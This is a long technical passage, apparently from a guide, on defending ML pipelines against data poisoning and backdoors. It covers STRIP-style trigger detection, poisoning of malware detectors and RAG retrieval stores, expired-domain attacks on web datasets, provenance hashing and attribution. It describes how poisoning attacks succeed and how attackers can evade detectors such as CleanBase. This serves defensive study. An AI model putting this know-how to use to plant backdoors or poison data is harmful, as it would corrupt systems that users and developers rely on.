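The estimate that Shankar and Parameswaran propose, which reweights past accuracy by neighbourhood, needs a sensible way to group the records. A team without one can use the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. If a model makes 600 predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and 400 with a confidence of 0.6, its estimated accuracy is:

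(600 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 78%

This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time. Many models are overconfident, especially on unfamiliar inputs. A variation partly corrects for this using labelled held-out records. Suppose the model is right on 80% of them. The team finds the confidence level that 80% of those predictions exceed, say 0.7. If 65% of live predictions exceed 0.7, the estimated live accuracy is 65%.

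Neither calculation can detect real drift, and neither can tests on the inputs. If riders start tipping more on the same kinds of rides, the model's accuracy changes, but its confidence and the estimate stay the same.

Confidence is even less useful for detecting a backdoor, because a model that has learned a trigger well usually assigns very high confidence to the attacker's answer.

Labelling a small random sample makes fewer assumptions. If a model is right on 80 of 100 randomly chosen requests, its accuracy is probably between about 72% and 88%. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 80% to 55%, but not a fall to 76%. A sample this small will almost certainly miss a trigger that appears in one request in 100,000.

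### Testing live inputs for triggers

Most triggers work on any input, which a defender can exploit. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, describe a face-recognition model that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of black-rimmed glasses as a person with special access. If the defender blends a photo of someone in those glasses with a photo of someone else, the model may still detect the glasses and identify the same person. Blending two ordinary faces should make its prediction much less certain.

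STRIP tests each incoming image as follows:

1. Blend the image with each of N clean images chosen at random.
2. Run the model on every blend, which gives a probability yᵢ for each class i.
3. Calculate the entropy of each prediction, a measure of its uncertainty: Hₙ = −(sum over classes of yᵢ × log₂ yᵢ)
4. Average the N results: H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N
5. Flag the image if H is below a threshold.

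A prediction split equally among four classes has an entropy of 2 bits. One that gives 99% to one class and 1% to another has an entropy of 0.08 bits.

The defender sets the threshold using clean images, so they don't need an example of the trigger. Gao and colleagues assume that the entropies of clean images follow a normal distribution, so a threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean should flag 1% of clean images. For one CIFAR-10 model, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation was 0.30, which gives a threshold of 0.27, close to the 0.28 they report.

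The formula measures how uncertain the model is about each blend, whereas the paper describes measuring how much the predicted class varies from blend to blend. If the model confidently assigned 100 blends of a clean image to 100 different classes, every Hₙ would be near zero and STRIP would flag the image. The formula works because blends of clean images tend to be ambiguous.

Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of dataset and trigger with 100 blends per image. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, STRIP missed no triggered images in four combinations and 1.85% in the fifth, which used a small square as the trigger on handwritten digits. They write that this setting always kept misses below 1%, but the 1.85% result contradicts that. Ten blends were enough for road signs and added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6, though a team could run them in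 parallel.

With a 1% false-positive rate, a service that receives a million clean requests a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day. Nobody can review that many in real time, so the service would need an automatic response, such as passing flagged images to a different model.

STRIP assumes that the trigger works on nearly every input and still works after blending. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP isn't effective when a trigger works only on some classes. When they planted a trigger that worked on seven of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the entropies of triggered and clean images still differed, but a defender without triggered examples wouldn't know where to put the threshold. They also found that an attacker who controls training can make the two sets of entropies alike. In their test, this raised the entropy of clean images to more than 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten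 classes, which could arouse suspicion.

### Later tests of STRIP and its alternatives

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested STRIP on a model that identifies speakers by voice. STRIP's AUC was above 99.9% for the three triggers that add a sound to the recording, such as a steady tone. It was only about 76% for triggers that change the room acoustics or the emotion in the voice, because STRIP blends in another recording, which destroys those triggers.

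Wang and colleagues' method, STEP, also applies mild distortions, such as resampling or a slight change of speed. These leave a speaker recognisable but often break the kind of trigger that STRIP misses. STEP flags a recording if its prediction is too stable under blending or too fragile under mild distortion. This raised the average AUC across seven attacks from 90.4% to 97.9%, but requires 26 extra model runs per recording. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, STEP misses 4.5% of triggered recordings and flags 4.5% of clean ones. Wang and colleagues did not test STEP against an attacker who adapts to it.

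*IDEA* (2026) tested STRIP on AI agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. STRIP caught 93.7% of the steps where the trigger was a visible patch, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%, but caught at most 16.9% of the steps with any other kind of trigger. A vision-language model asked to judge the screens caught 48.1% of pop-up triggers and at most 2.8% of any other kind. STRIP's original results therefore seem to hold mainly for triggers like the ones it was designed to catch.

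Many language-model services save time by having a small draft model propose the next few words, and the large model accepts those that fit its own predictions. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors the acceptance rate to detect backdoors. When a trigger activates a backdoor in the large model, the clean draft model still proposes ordinary text, so the large model accepts less of it. Across four attacks, the acceptance rate fell by 45 to 51 percentage points, and the AUC from a single query was 0.929 to 0.974. The test used 300 pairs of prompts and a large model of only 3 billion parameters. If both models had trained on the same poisoned text, both might produce the attacker's answer, and the acceptance rate might not fall.

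### Retraining a malware detector

Live data sometimes arrives too fast for people to label. For malware detection, *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malicious programs a day. Detectors therefore retrain on files that other software has labelled.

The researchers used a subset of 12,500 Windows programs, half of them malicious. They trained a detector on part of the data, then retrained it after adding disguised malicious files labeled "harmless". In the most damaging case, these files made up 2.85% of the data.

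| Measured on held-out files | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94.7% | 86.0% |
| False-positive rate | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| AUC | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Alarm threshold | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Out of every 1,000 malicious files, the detector now missed 140 instead of 53. A team that monitored only AUC wouldn't have noticed, because the detector still ranked malicious files above harmless ones about as well as before. The main change was in the alarm threshold. Dolejš and colleagues tuned the detector for a low false-positive rate, and malicious files labelled "harmless" probably looked like false positives, which pushed the threshold up. If so, resetting the threshold on correctly labelled files would restore much of the recall.

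More poisoning did not necessarily cause more damage. Other, more heavily altered sets of files made up 5.2% to 6.7% of the data, but recall stayed at 93% or higher. Performance stayed stable when the poisoned files had their correct labels.

To protect the pipeline, the researchers trained three more models on a separate, unpoisoned part of the data. Each looked at different properties of a file, and the pipeline accepted a file only if all three agreed on its label. This filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files and kept 84.5% of the clean data. The model that examined file structure caught 94.2% by itself. The other two added little and made more mistakes on ordinary files, so they may account for most of the clean data lost.

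If 5% of incoming files were poisoned, only about a quarter of the files the filter stopped would be poisoned. The rest would be clean, and might include the unusual new files that are most useful for training the detector.

The paper doesn't report the detector's recall after filtering, so we don't know how much of the damage the filter would have undone. The 95.6% figure comes from files that did relatively little harm, although Dolejš and colleagues write that the structural model easily detects the more damaging ones too. They describe the evaluation as preliminary. It assumes the attacker and defender use similar features and covers a single round of poisoning, whereas a real pipeline retrains repeatedly.

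### Slow poisoning and a fixed reference

An attacker who can submit data over many rounds can add poison gradually, so that each new partition looks like the previous ones. Suppose the attacker raises the poisoned share of a team's daily records by 0.2 percentage points every day. The poison can change the KS distance between two partitions by at most the difference in their poisoned shares, which is 0.002 for consecutive days. After 30 days, 6% of the day's records are poisoned.

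| Today's partition compared with | Largest KS distance the poison can cause | Alarm threshold (5% level) |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| The past seven days combined | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 trusted records from before the attack | 0.060 | 0.019 |

The first two comparisons look the same on day 30 as on day 10 because the baseline rises with the poison. The trusted set does not change, so the comparison against it passes the threshold after about ten days if the poison is as extreme as possible. Subtler poison would take longer or might never reach the threshold.

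A constant share of poison moves a baseline much less than a growing share does. For example, a filter might accept values within 3 units of the previous batch's mean. If ordinary values average 0 and a tenth of each accepted batch is poison at the upper limit, the mean moves to 0.3, then to 0.33, and soon stops because the ordinary records pull it back. The attacker has to raise the poisoned share to push it further. Ordinary records limit the shift less in a system that labels new data with its own previous model, since one model's mistakes become the next one's training labels.

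Teams can use a trusted set to test retrained models as well as data. Suppose each of 30 retrainings lowers a malware detector's recall by 0.3 percentage points. In a test on 1,000 malicious files, each retrained model misses three more files than the previous one, which is easy to dismiss as chance, but the thirtieth misses 90 more than the original model.

The trusted set needs to stay out of training, and the team should check every record before adding it. Otherwise the set becomes another rolling baseline. It also goes out of date, so after a year a clean partition may differ from it as much as a poisoned one does. The team can add verified recent records, keep the old ones as a separate test, and look at both results, but someone still has to decide whether a gradual change is real.

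### Poison in a retrieval store

A retrieval system computes a representation of the user's question, finds the documents in its store with the most similar representations, and gives them to the language model as evidence. A poisoned document can therefore affect answers as soon as the system indexes it. According to *TRIS* (2026), the earlier PoisonedRAG attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five poisoned documents for each question it targeted.

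A document can be relevant to a question and still be poisoned. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) explains that poisoned documents lie very close to the target question, since otherwise the system wouldn't retrieve them. A filter that uses only this distance could delete the most useful documents along with the poisoned ones.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, compare the documents with each other before anyone uses the store. Attackers often insert several documents about the same question to make sure the system retrieves them, and those documents tend to be unusually alike. CleanBase works in three steps:

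1. Connect each document to its 10 most similar neighbours.
2. Keep only connections whose similarity exceeds μ + 2.5σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a sample of the connections.
3. Flag every group of at least three documents that are all connected to one another.

Jin and colleagues tested this on six document collections and compared it with two detectors that examine one document at a time. Five attacks were general and gave the model instructions, and four were designed for retrieval. The ranges below span the attacks' averages across the collections.

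| Detector | Average false-positive rate | Poison missed, general attacks | Poison missed, retrieval attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 27.9% | 0–0.1% | 4–45% |
| DataSentinel | 0.4% | 19–70% | 52–99% |
| CleanBase | 1.9% | 0–2% | 0–34% |

In one collection, removing the documents CleanBase flagged reduced the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 97% to 6%. CleanBase was much less effective against a version of the attack in which the attacker has full access to the retriever. On Natural Questions, a collection of 2.68 million documents, it missed 73% of the poisoned documents from that version, and the success rate fell only from 91% to 73%.

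CleanBase's false-positive rate on Natural Questions was 1.8%, or about 48,000 harmless documents. With 500 poisoned documents in the store, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged documents would be poisoned. Deleting all the flagged documents barely affected the answers, because other documents in the collection contained the same facts. But a company's internal manual may have only one page on each subject, or several nearly identical versions of a policy that would look like an attack.

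An attacker who inserts only one or two documents can't form a group of three. Jin and colleagues found that attackers could largely evade CleanBase by using fewer or less similar documents, but this also made the attack less successful.

### Agreement among retrieved documents

Some defences run when a question arrives and check whether the retrieved documents support the same answer. ReliabilityRAG, for example, generates an answer from each document separately and looks for inconsistencies. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it took 163 seconds per question, compared with 8 seconds for ordinary retrieval. Another such filter, TrustRAG, took 20 seconds. It reduced the average attack success rate to about 9%, as CleanBase did, but it also removed useful documents, and the share of ordinary questions for which the system retrieved at least one correct document fell from 66% to 55%.

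Checking retrieved documents for agreement also depends on having enough clean ones. Under PoisonedRAG, 98% of the documents retrieved from Natural Questions were malicious, so a simple majority vote would have favoured the attacker. Retrieving a longer list before filtering helps, because five poisoned documents may make up most of the top five but not of the top 20.

*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) combines contradictions between documents with four other signals, such as suspicious instructions and unusual formatting. It weights each document's probability of being poisoned by its similarity to the question:

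overall probability = sum of (similarity × probability of poison) / sum of similarities

For two documents with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 and poison probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the similarity-weighted average is 0.52, compared with 0.45 for a plain average. Weighting prevents a suspicious but barely relevant document from causing the whole set to be flagged. The paper acknowledges that these signals do not detect a changed value in an otherwise unchanged document. A medical page that gives a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg would be an example.

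### Tracing an answer to a document

When a user reports a wrong answer, the team needs to know which retrieved document caused it. The direct test is to remove each document in turn and generate the answer again. If the error disappears only when document 3 is removed, that document is probably responsible. With ten documents, this takes ten extra runs. The test fails if several poisoned documents make the same claim, because removing any one leaves the others. The team would then have to remove groups of similar documents.

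Inspecting the model's attention could be quicker. *When Context Bites* (2026) reports that a model normally spreads its attention across the relevant documents, but concentrates it on the poisoned ones during an attack. Its method, D-SCAN, uses this difference to detect attacks as they happen. The paper also reports that poisoned answers often have a higher average probability per word than clean ones, so a confidence check could rate them as more reliable. Concentrated attention suggests which document to read first, but it doesn't prove poisoning, because a model may also concentrate on the only document that answers the question.

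Either test requires a log of which document versions the system retrieved for each answer. With that log, the team can also find other users who received answers based on the same document. Deleting the document protects later answers without retraining, but the team still has to correct stored answers and remove affected conversations from future training data.

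## Provenance records and tracing a fault to its source

To trace a bad answer or a failed check, a team needs records of where each dataset came from and what happened to it. Many of these records rely on hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Developers also use hashes to find exact copies.

### Four records for one dataset

Suppose the taxi team receives a file of a million rides and puts it through three transformations. After each one, the pipeline hashes the result with SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. The codes below are invented and shortened.

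| Step | Output | Rows | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the file | Raw rides | 1,000,000 | 7c1e |
| Remove invalid rides | Clean rides | 960,000 | b04a |
| Calculate features | Features | 960,000 | 19df |
| Add labels | Training table | 960,000 | e6b2 |

Changing one tip by a cent produces a completely different content hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the team hashes the clean rides file again a month later and still gets b04a, the file has not changed.

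**Signed manifest.** A manifest lists the files in a dataset with their hashes. Someone who can edit both a file and its manifest can replace the old hash with a new one, so the pipeline signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce a valid one. The signature protects the manifest only if people who can edit the data can't get the key.

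A **dataset snapshot** is a copy of the dataset fixed at one moment. A hash shows that a file changed, but the team needs the old copy to find out what changed. Some tools use "snapshot" for much less than a full copy. In Filoma's *data integrity* documentation, a "fast" snapshot covers only each file's name, size and modification time. It can miss a label changed from "cat" to "dog", because the file size stays the same and software can reset the modification time.

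In a lineage graph, each node is a dataset or model, and each link records the code version and settings used to produce one from another. The team can follow the links back from a model to the raw rides, or forward from the raw rides to every model trained on them. For synthetic data, the graph should include the model that generated it, because a student model can pick up its teacher's traits even from data unrelated to those traits.

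The graph shows that cleaning removed 40,000 rides, but not which ones or why. *BaseCamp* (Bandara, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a DNA-sequencing pipeline that keeps a ledger of everything its filters remove. The paper reports that comparing stages also revealed samples that passed every individual check but were implausible overall. In the taxi pipeline, losing a few rides at each of two stages might be acceptable, but not if both stages lose rides from the same neighbourhood.

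### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash shows that data has not changed since someone hashed it, but not that the data was good at that time. If the distances were already in kilometres when the rides arrived, all four hashes will still match. A signature has the same limit, since it shows which key signed a file but not whether anyone checked the contents.

Hashes are most useful for working out when a change happened. Suppose the clean rides no longer match b04a, but the features still match 19df. Someone must have changed the stored rides after the pipeline calculated the features. The current model is unaffected, but the change will reach the next model if the team recalculates the features from that file.

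### Web datasets whose contents change

Many large image datasets are lists of links and captions, and each user downloads the images from those links. When a domain's registration lapses, someone else can buy the domain and serve different images at the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of ten such datasets was exposed to this in 2022. The table shows the results for five of them.

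| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of any of the ten datasets.

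For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues replaced only 1,000 images in a private copy, without poisoning any public dataset, and trained a model on that copy. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

One proposed defence is for the publisher to include a SHA-256 hash of every image in the list. The download software then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. This blocks all replaced images if the publisher hashed the originals before an attack.

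Website owners often resize, crop or re-encode images, and any of these changes an image's cryptographic hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A check that rejects images whose hashes don't match would therefore discard 62% of the available images, most of them probably harmless. A check that uses perceptual hashes, which are designed to stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can alter a poisoned image to pass this check.

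A hash also can't help if the content is already bad when the publisher records it. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles could have entered one before editors reverted them. They consider that share unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits editing and bans abusive accounts. They suggest delaying each snapshot and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%.

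### What dataset publishers have done since

After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, maintainers added SHA-256 hashes to six datasets: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Three datasets released in 2023, after the paper first appeared, did not include hashes.

Publishing hashes helps only if people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. They added a verification option to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they recorded. To verify images, users have to specify which column contains the published hashes, according to the tool's documentation. By default, the tool calculates and stores a hash of whatever it downloads. This hash records what a team trained on, but doesn't show whether the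 image has changed since publication.

Hosting the images avoids the problem of changing links. *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 12.4 million images that the maintainers host themselves. They can do this because the images are in the public domain or carry an equivalent licence, which isn't true of most images on the web. For two sources that accept public uploads, they waited two weeks before collecting new images so that moderators could review them first.

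The maintainers also keep a changelog for each image and replace removed images with similar ones. This keeps the dataset's size and overall character stable, but two teams that trained on "Public Domain 12M" may have used different images. Their lineage records should therefore include the version or a hash.

Teams that still download from links should record why each image is missing. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found that 35.4% of download errors for the large dataset DataComp CommonPool came from broken or dead links, and 19.0% from websites refusing access. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that a minimum-size rule caused most of the losses after downloading in an April 2026 download of DataComp images. A team that logs only the total number of missing images could overlook a rise in hash mismatches among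 these ordinary losses.

### Changed labels inside a pipeline

Someone with access to a pipeline can change the data after it arrives. Dahme (2025) tested this in *Poisoned Acoustics* on about 9,600 recordings of Melbourne traffic, using a model that identifies vehicle types. One attack relabeled some truck recordings as "car".

| Truck labels changed | Overall accuracy | Trucks misclassified as cars |
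|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 86.4% | 95.7% |

Another attack changed 48 labels and added a small mark as a trigger to the spectrograms that the model reads. Overall accuracy was 87.4%, and the model misclassified 94.9% of truck recordings whether or not they had the mark. Monitoring overall accuracy would not have caught either attack.

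Trucks make up 2.7% of the recordings. If a model gets every truck wrong and does as well as before on everything else, its overall accuracy falls by at most 2.7 percentage points. The 48 changed labels covered 0.5% of the dataset, but about 26% of the roughly 182 truck recordings in the training data.

Some of the measurements are hard to reconcile. If the clean model had recognised nearly all trucks, losing about 96% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The clean model may already have misclassified many trucks, perhaps as buses. The largest attack also changed 192 truck labels, more than the 182 reported as available. The arithmetic about rare classes still holds. Overall accuracy was a poor measure anyway, because a model that always predicts "car" would score 84%.

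Dahme also lists which controls should catch each attack, but does not report testing most of them. According to this list, checking results for each class would reveal the changed labels but not the trigger attack. In the measured results, however, the trigger attack also made the model misclassify ordinary trucks, so a per-class check would also reveal it. The check would miss a trigger attack only if the attack did not affect how the model classified ordinary trucks.

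According to the list, hashes of the label files should also catch changed labels, but they can do so only if the change happens after hashing. A compromised annotation company, one of the attackers Dahme considers, could supply wrong labels before anyone calculates a hash.

The proposed defence combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The pipeline hashes each recording's identifier, label and file hashes together. It then hashes these results in pairs and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. Changing any label changes the root, so the training program can stop if the root doesn't match the signed one. With 9,600 recordings, a team can check that one recording belongs to the approved dataset using about 14 other hashes instead of all of them.

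### A file that attacks the software reading it

Checking an incoming file usually means opening it, which can be dangerous. In May 2022, the data-monitoring company Zectonal demonstrated that a malicious value in a data file could exploit Log4Shell, a known flaw in a widely used logging component. *Log4j Vulnerability Puts Enterprise Data Lakes and AI at Risk* (Maury, 2022) reports that the exploit gave the researchers remote access to software inside a private cloud network. An attacker with such access might be able to poison training data.

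Zectonal has a commercial interest in this risk, and the demonstration depended on outdated software. Urgent Communications' *Log4Shell exploit threatens enterprise data lakes, AI poisoning* reports that the company's founder acknowledged an attacker would first need to compromise a file upstream. The demonstration is evidence that such an attack is possible, but not that it is common.

A signature would not reveal tampering that happened before the supplier signed the file. Teams can reduce the risk by regularly updating the software that opens new files, running it in isolation and denying it permission to change existing training data.

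### From an alert to its source

Suppose the taxi team buys the same number of ride records from each of three suppliers. On Thursday, the team gets an alert that the average trip distance in the training table has jumped. The lineage graph lists the datasets that fed the table, and the team compares each one's average trip distance with the average in Wednesday's snapshot of that dataset.

| Dataset | Wednesday's average | Thursday's average |
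|---|---|---|
| Supplier A's rides | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Supplier B's rides | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Supplier C's rides | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Clean rides | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Training table | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The change is already present in supplier B's file, so the team's own code didn't cause it. In a long pipeline, checking the middle step first saves time. If the data is still normal there, the fault must be later. Repeating this check on the remaining steps finds the faulty step among 16 in four comparisons.

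The team can then use the pickup and drop-off points to recalculate some of B's distances. If B's figures are consistently about 1.6 times the expected values, the likely cause is a switch from miles to kilometres. Feature names can also provide clues, as they did with the audio bug at Meta.

Next, the team quarantines B's data. The pipeline stops accepting new files from B and sets aside those received since the change, without deleting them. The team then follows the lineage graph forward to list the features, models and stored predictions that used those files. If the team can't tell when the change began, it should quarantine B's files back to the last snapshot it checked.

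Comparing snapshots can also expose an attack. In the traffic example, comparing the current labels with a snapshot from before the change would immediately identify the 48 altered recordings. But if the labels were already wrong when they arrived, the team has no correct version to compare them with and must trace the fault back from the model's behavior.

### Finding the records behind a prediction

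Data attribution estimates how much each training record contributed to a particular prediction. One widely cited method is TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derive from the way a model learns. When a model trains on a record z, it adjusts its parameters w to lower the loss on that record:

new w = old w − η × g(z)

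Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The gradient g(z) has one number for each parameter, which measures how quickly the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. The same step also changes the loss on any other example z′. If the step is small, the loss on z′ falls by approximately:

η × g(z) · g(z′)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. TracIn adds these amounts over every step that used z. Calculating this exactly would require replaying the whole training run, so the practical version uses k checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

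influence(z, z′) = η₁ × g₁(z) · g₁(z′) + … + ηₖ × gₖ(z) · gₖ(z′)

Suppose a model has classified a truck as a car. To find the training records that contributed to the mistake, we can calculate the truck's loss using the wrong label, "car". A positive influence then means that training on a record made this mistake more likely. The following example uses two checkpoints of a two-parameter model trained with a learning rate of 0.1.

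| Checkpoint | Truck's gradient | Record A's gradient | A's influence | Record B's gradient | B's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.7 | (−1, 1) | −0.1 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.1 | (0, −1) | −0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.8 | | −0.2 |

Record A pushed the model towards "car" and B pushed it away, so a reviewer should look at A first.

A more direct test is to remove a record, retrain the model and see whether the prediction changes. Garima and colleagues point out that this fails when the data contains near-copies of the record. TracIn can still give each copy a high score, which is useful because poisoned records often resemble one another.

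To test TracIn on wrong labels, Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, so at least 40% of those images were mislabelled. Two older methods found less than half of the wrong labels in the same share of the data. This is good evidence that TracIn can find unusual records, but only indirect evidence that it can trace one bad prediction to its causes.

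### Attribution in language models

TracIn requires a lot of storage and computing for large models and datasets. At two bytes per number, a gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes. Storing one for each of a billion documents would take 14 exabytes (14 billion gigabytes) per checkpoint. Compressing each gradient to about 4,000 numbers would reduce this to around 8 terabytes, but the team would still have to calculate every gradient, which takes roughly as much computing as another pass through all the training data for each checkpoint.

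A team can reduce the computing resources needed by first using lineage to narrow the search. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains that TracIn can score a whole dataset by adding up the influence of its records. The team can therefore sum the gradients of all documents from each source and store only the totals. For 50 sources and a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 700 gigabytes per checkpoint. However, a small amount of poison in a large source may barely change its total, so a source with a low score may still contain poisoned documents.

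The scores are also approximate. The derivation assumes that the model trains on one record at a time with the simplest form of gradient descent, an assumption that *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* adds that a few outliers with very large gradients can score too high. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists using only selected checkpoints as a possible source of error.

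A high score is therefore a reason to read a document, but it doesn't prove that the document caused the behaviour. To test this, a team can retrain two smaller models, one without the highest-scoring documents and one without the same number of randomly chosen documents. If the behaviour disappears only in the first model, the highest-scoring documents probably contributed to it.

### Working back from a misclassification

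*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from a known misclassification and narrows down which training data could have caused it. It groups the training examples by their effect on the model, then repeatedly rules out groups that did not contribute to the mistake.

Suppose a model trained on eight groups of 1,000 recordings gives a truck a 95% probability of being a car. Removing the effect of any one of seven groups leaves the probability at about 95%, but removing only the eighth group's effect lowers it to 30%. The team can rule out the seven groups, divide the eighth into smaller groups and repeat the test.

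The probability is more informative than the final answer. If the poison is split between two groups, removing either one might lower the probability of "car" from 95% to 80%. The model would still answer "car", so a team that looked only at the answer would wrongly rule out both groups.

This approach needs an example of the attack succeeding, so it can explain an incident but can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. The team also has to confirm that the example is not an ordinary mistake, since a model trained on clean data can also mistake the sound of an unusual truck for a car.

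### Telling an accident from an attack

The pattern of errors is one clue to whether they were introduced deliberately. A software fault usually affects every record that passed through the same code, and often begins with a new release. Errors that affect only selected records and all favour the same outcome are more suspicious. They aren't conclusive, though, because an annotator who chooses "car" whenever a recording is unclear would also mislabel trucks as cars, but rarely cars as trucks.

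If a file no longer matches its hash and the provenance records list no scheduled job that changed it, somebody may have edited it by hand. The team can check the access logs to see which account made the change and whether that account normally edits labels, then ask its owner whether they recognise the edit.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on web datasets by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. When they compared how the images looked, they found only one such domain among the CC3M domains with more than 10 images. It belonged to a speculator and returned adverts. Exact hashes flagged two more domains, but their registrations had lapsed without a change of owner, and the images had only been re-encoded.

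About 175 million images in LAION-400M, more than 40%, had changed within months of the dataset's release. Carlini and colleagues looked at a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none appeared malicious. Changed content alone is therefore very weak evidence of an attack.

Some cases will remain unclear. A team should save the original files and logs before repairing anything, because the repair can destroy the evidence. Until the team knows the cause, it is safer to treat the source as hostile and check its other contributions.

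### Rollback and retraining

The right repair depends on how far the bad data has travelled.

| Where the bad data went | Repair |
|---|---|
| Live inputs only | Fix the input and correct affected predictions |
| A retrieval store | Delete the document and correct stored answers |
| The latest model's training data | Return to the previous model, then retrain on repaired data |
| The training data of every available model | Retrain from before the bad data, or replace the model |

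A fault in live inputs also requires retraining if the team has already used the logged inputs to train a new model. In every case, the team should keep the affected records out of future training data.

Rolling back to an older model is quick, but the team needs the model file, the code and the feature definitions that the model used, including the units of each feature.

Not every bad record justifies retraining. If an accidental fault affected a few rides and the model does equally well on a trusted test set when trained with or without them, the team can repair the data and wait for the next scheduled training run. The same test can't rule out a backdoor. When the possible harm is serious, retraining without the suspected source is safer.

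Retraining a large language model from the beginning may be extremely expensive. A developer who logged the order of the training documents could spend less by resuming from a checkpoint saved before the first poisoned document. But if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first will appear on average only 0.4% of the way through training, so resuming from there would save almost nothing. Checkpoints are more useful when the poison arrived in one late batch, such as a fine-tuning dataset.

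### Planted test samples

A filter that has stopped working can look the same as a filter with nothing to catch, since neither raises any alerts. A team can tell them apart by regularly adding known bad samples to the incoming data:

1. Create samples for each check, such as a ride with a negative distance, a near-duplicate page or a harmless document containing a test trigger.
2. Record their identifiers and hashes in a list that the filters can't read.
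3. Add them to an ordinary partition before filtering.
4. Count how many the filters flag.
5. Remove all of them before training, and check the final dataset against the list.

If a filter catches all 30 planted samples, its true-positive rate on samples of that kind is probably above 90%, because a filter with a rate of 90% would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time. A team can also alter one value in a copy of a dataset and confirm that the training program does not load it.

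If a team forgets to remove 50 poisoned samples a day, it will have added 250 to the training data after five days, which was enough to plant a backdoor in a language model in the experiments. The samples should therefore be ones that would do no harm if the model were trained on them.

Planted samples test only the faults the team thought of. A filter that catches every planted trigger may still miss a new one, and if the samples never change, engineers may unintentionally tune the filter to them. Asking outsiders to design some of the tests helps with both problems. Banerjee and Aarne propose a larger version, in which the US government would organise exercises for private security companies to try to poison frontier models. These exercises would test the whole defence, including whether anyone responds to an alert.

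### Official guidance and law

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published voluntary guidance on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. ExecutiveGov reports that the guidance recommends running quality controls and verifying provenance when collecting data. It also recommends hashes and digital signatures, and covers drift as well as poisoning.

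The European Union's AI Act will make some of these practices compulsory for providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 10 requires providers to manage how they collect, label and clean training and testing data, and to keep track of its origin. The data has to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later training. Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or requires a particular tool such as a signed manifest.

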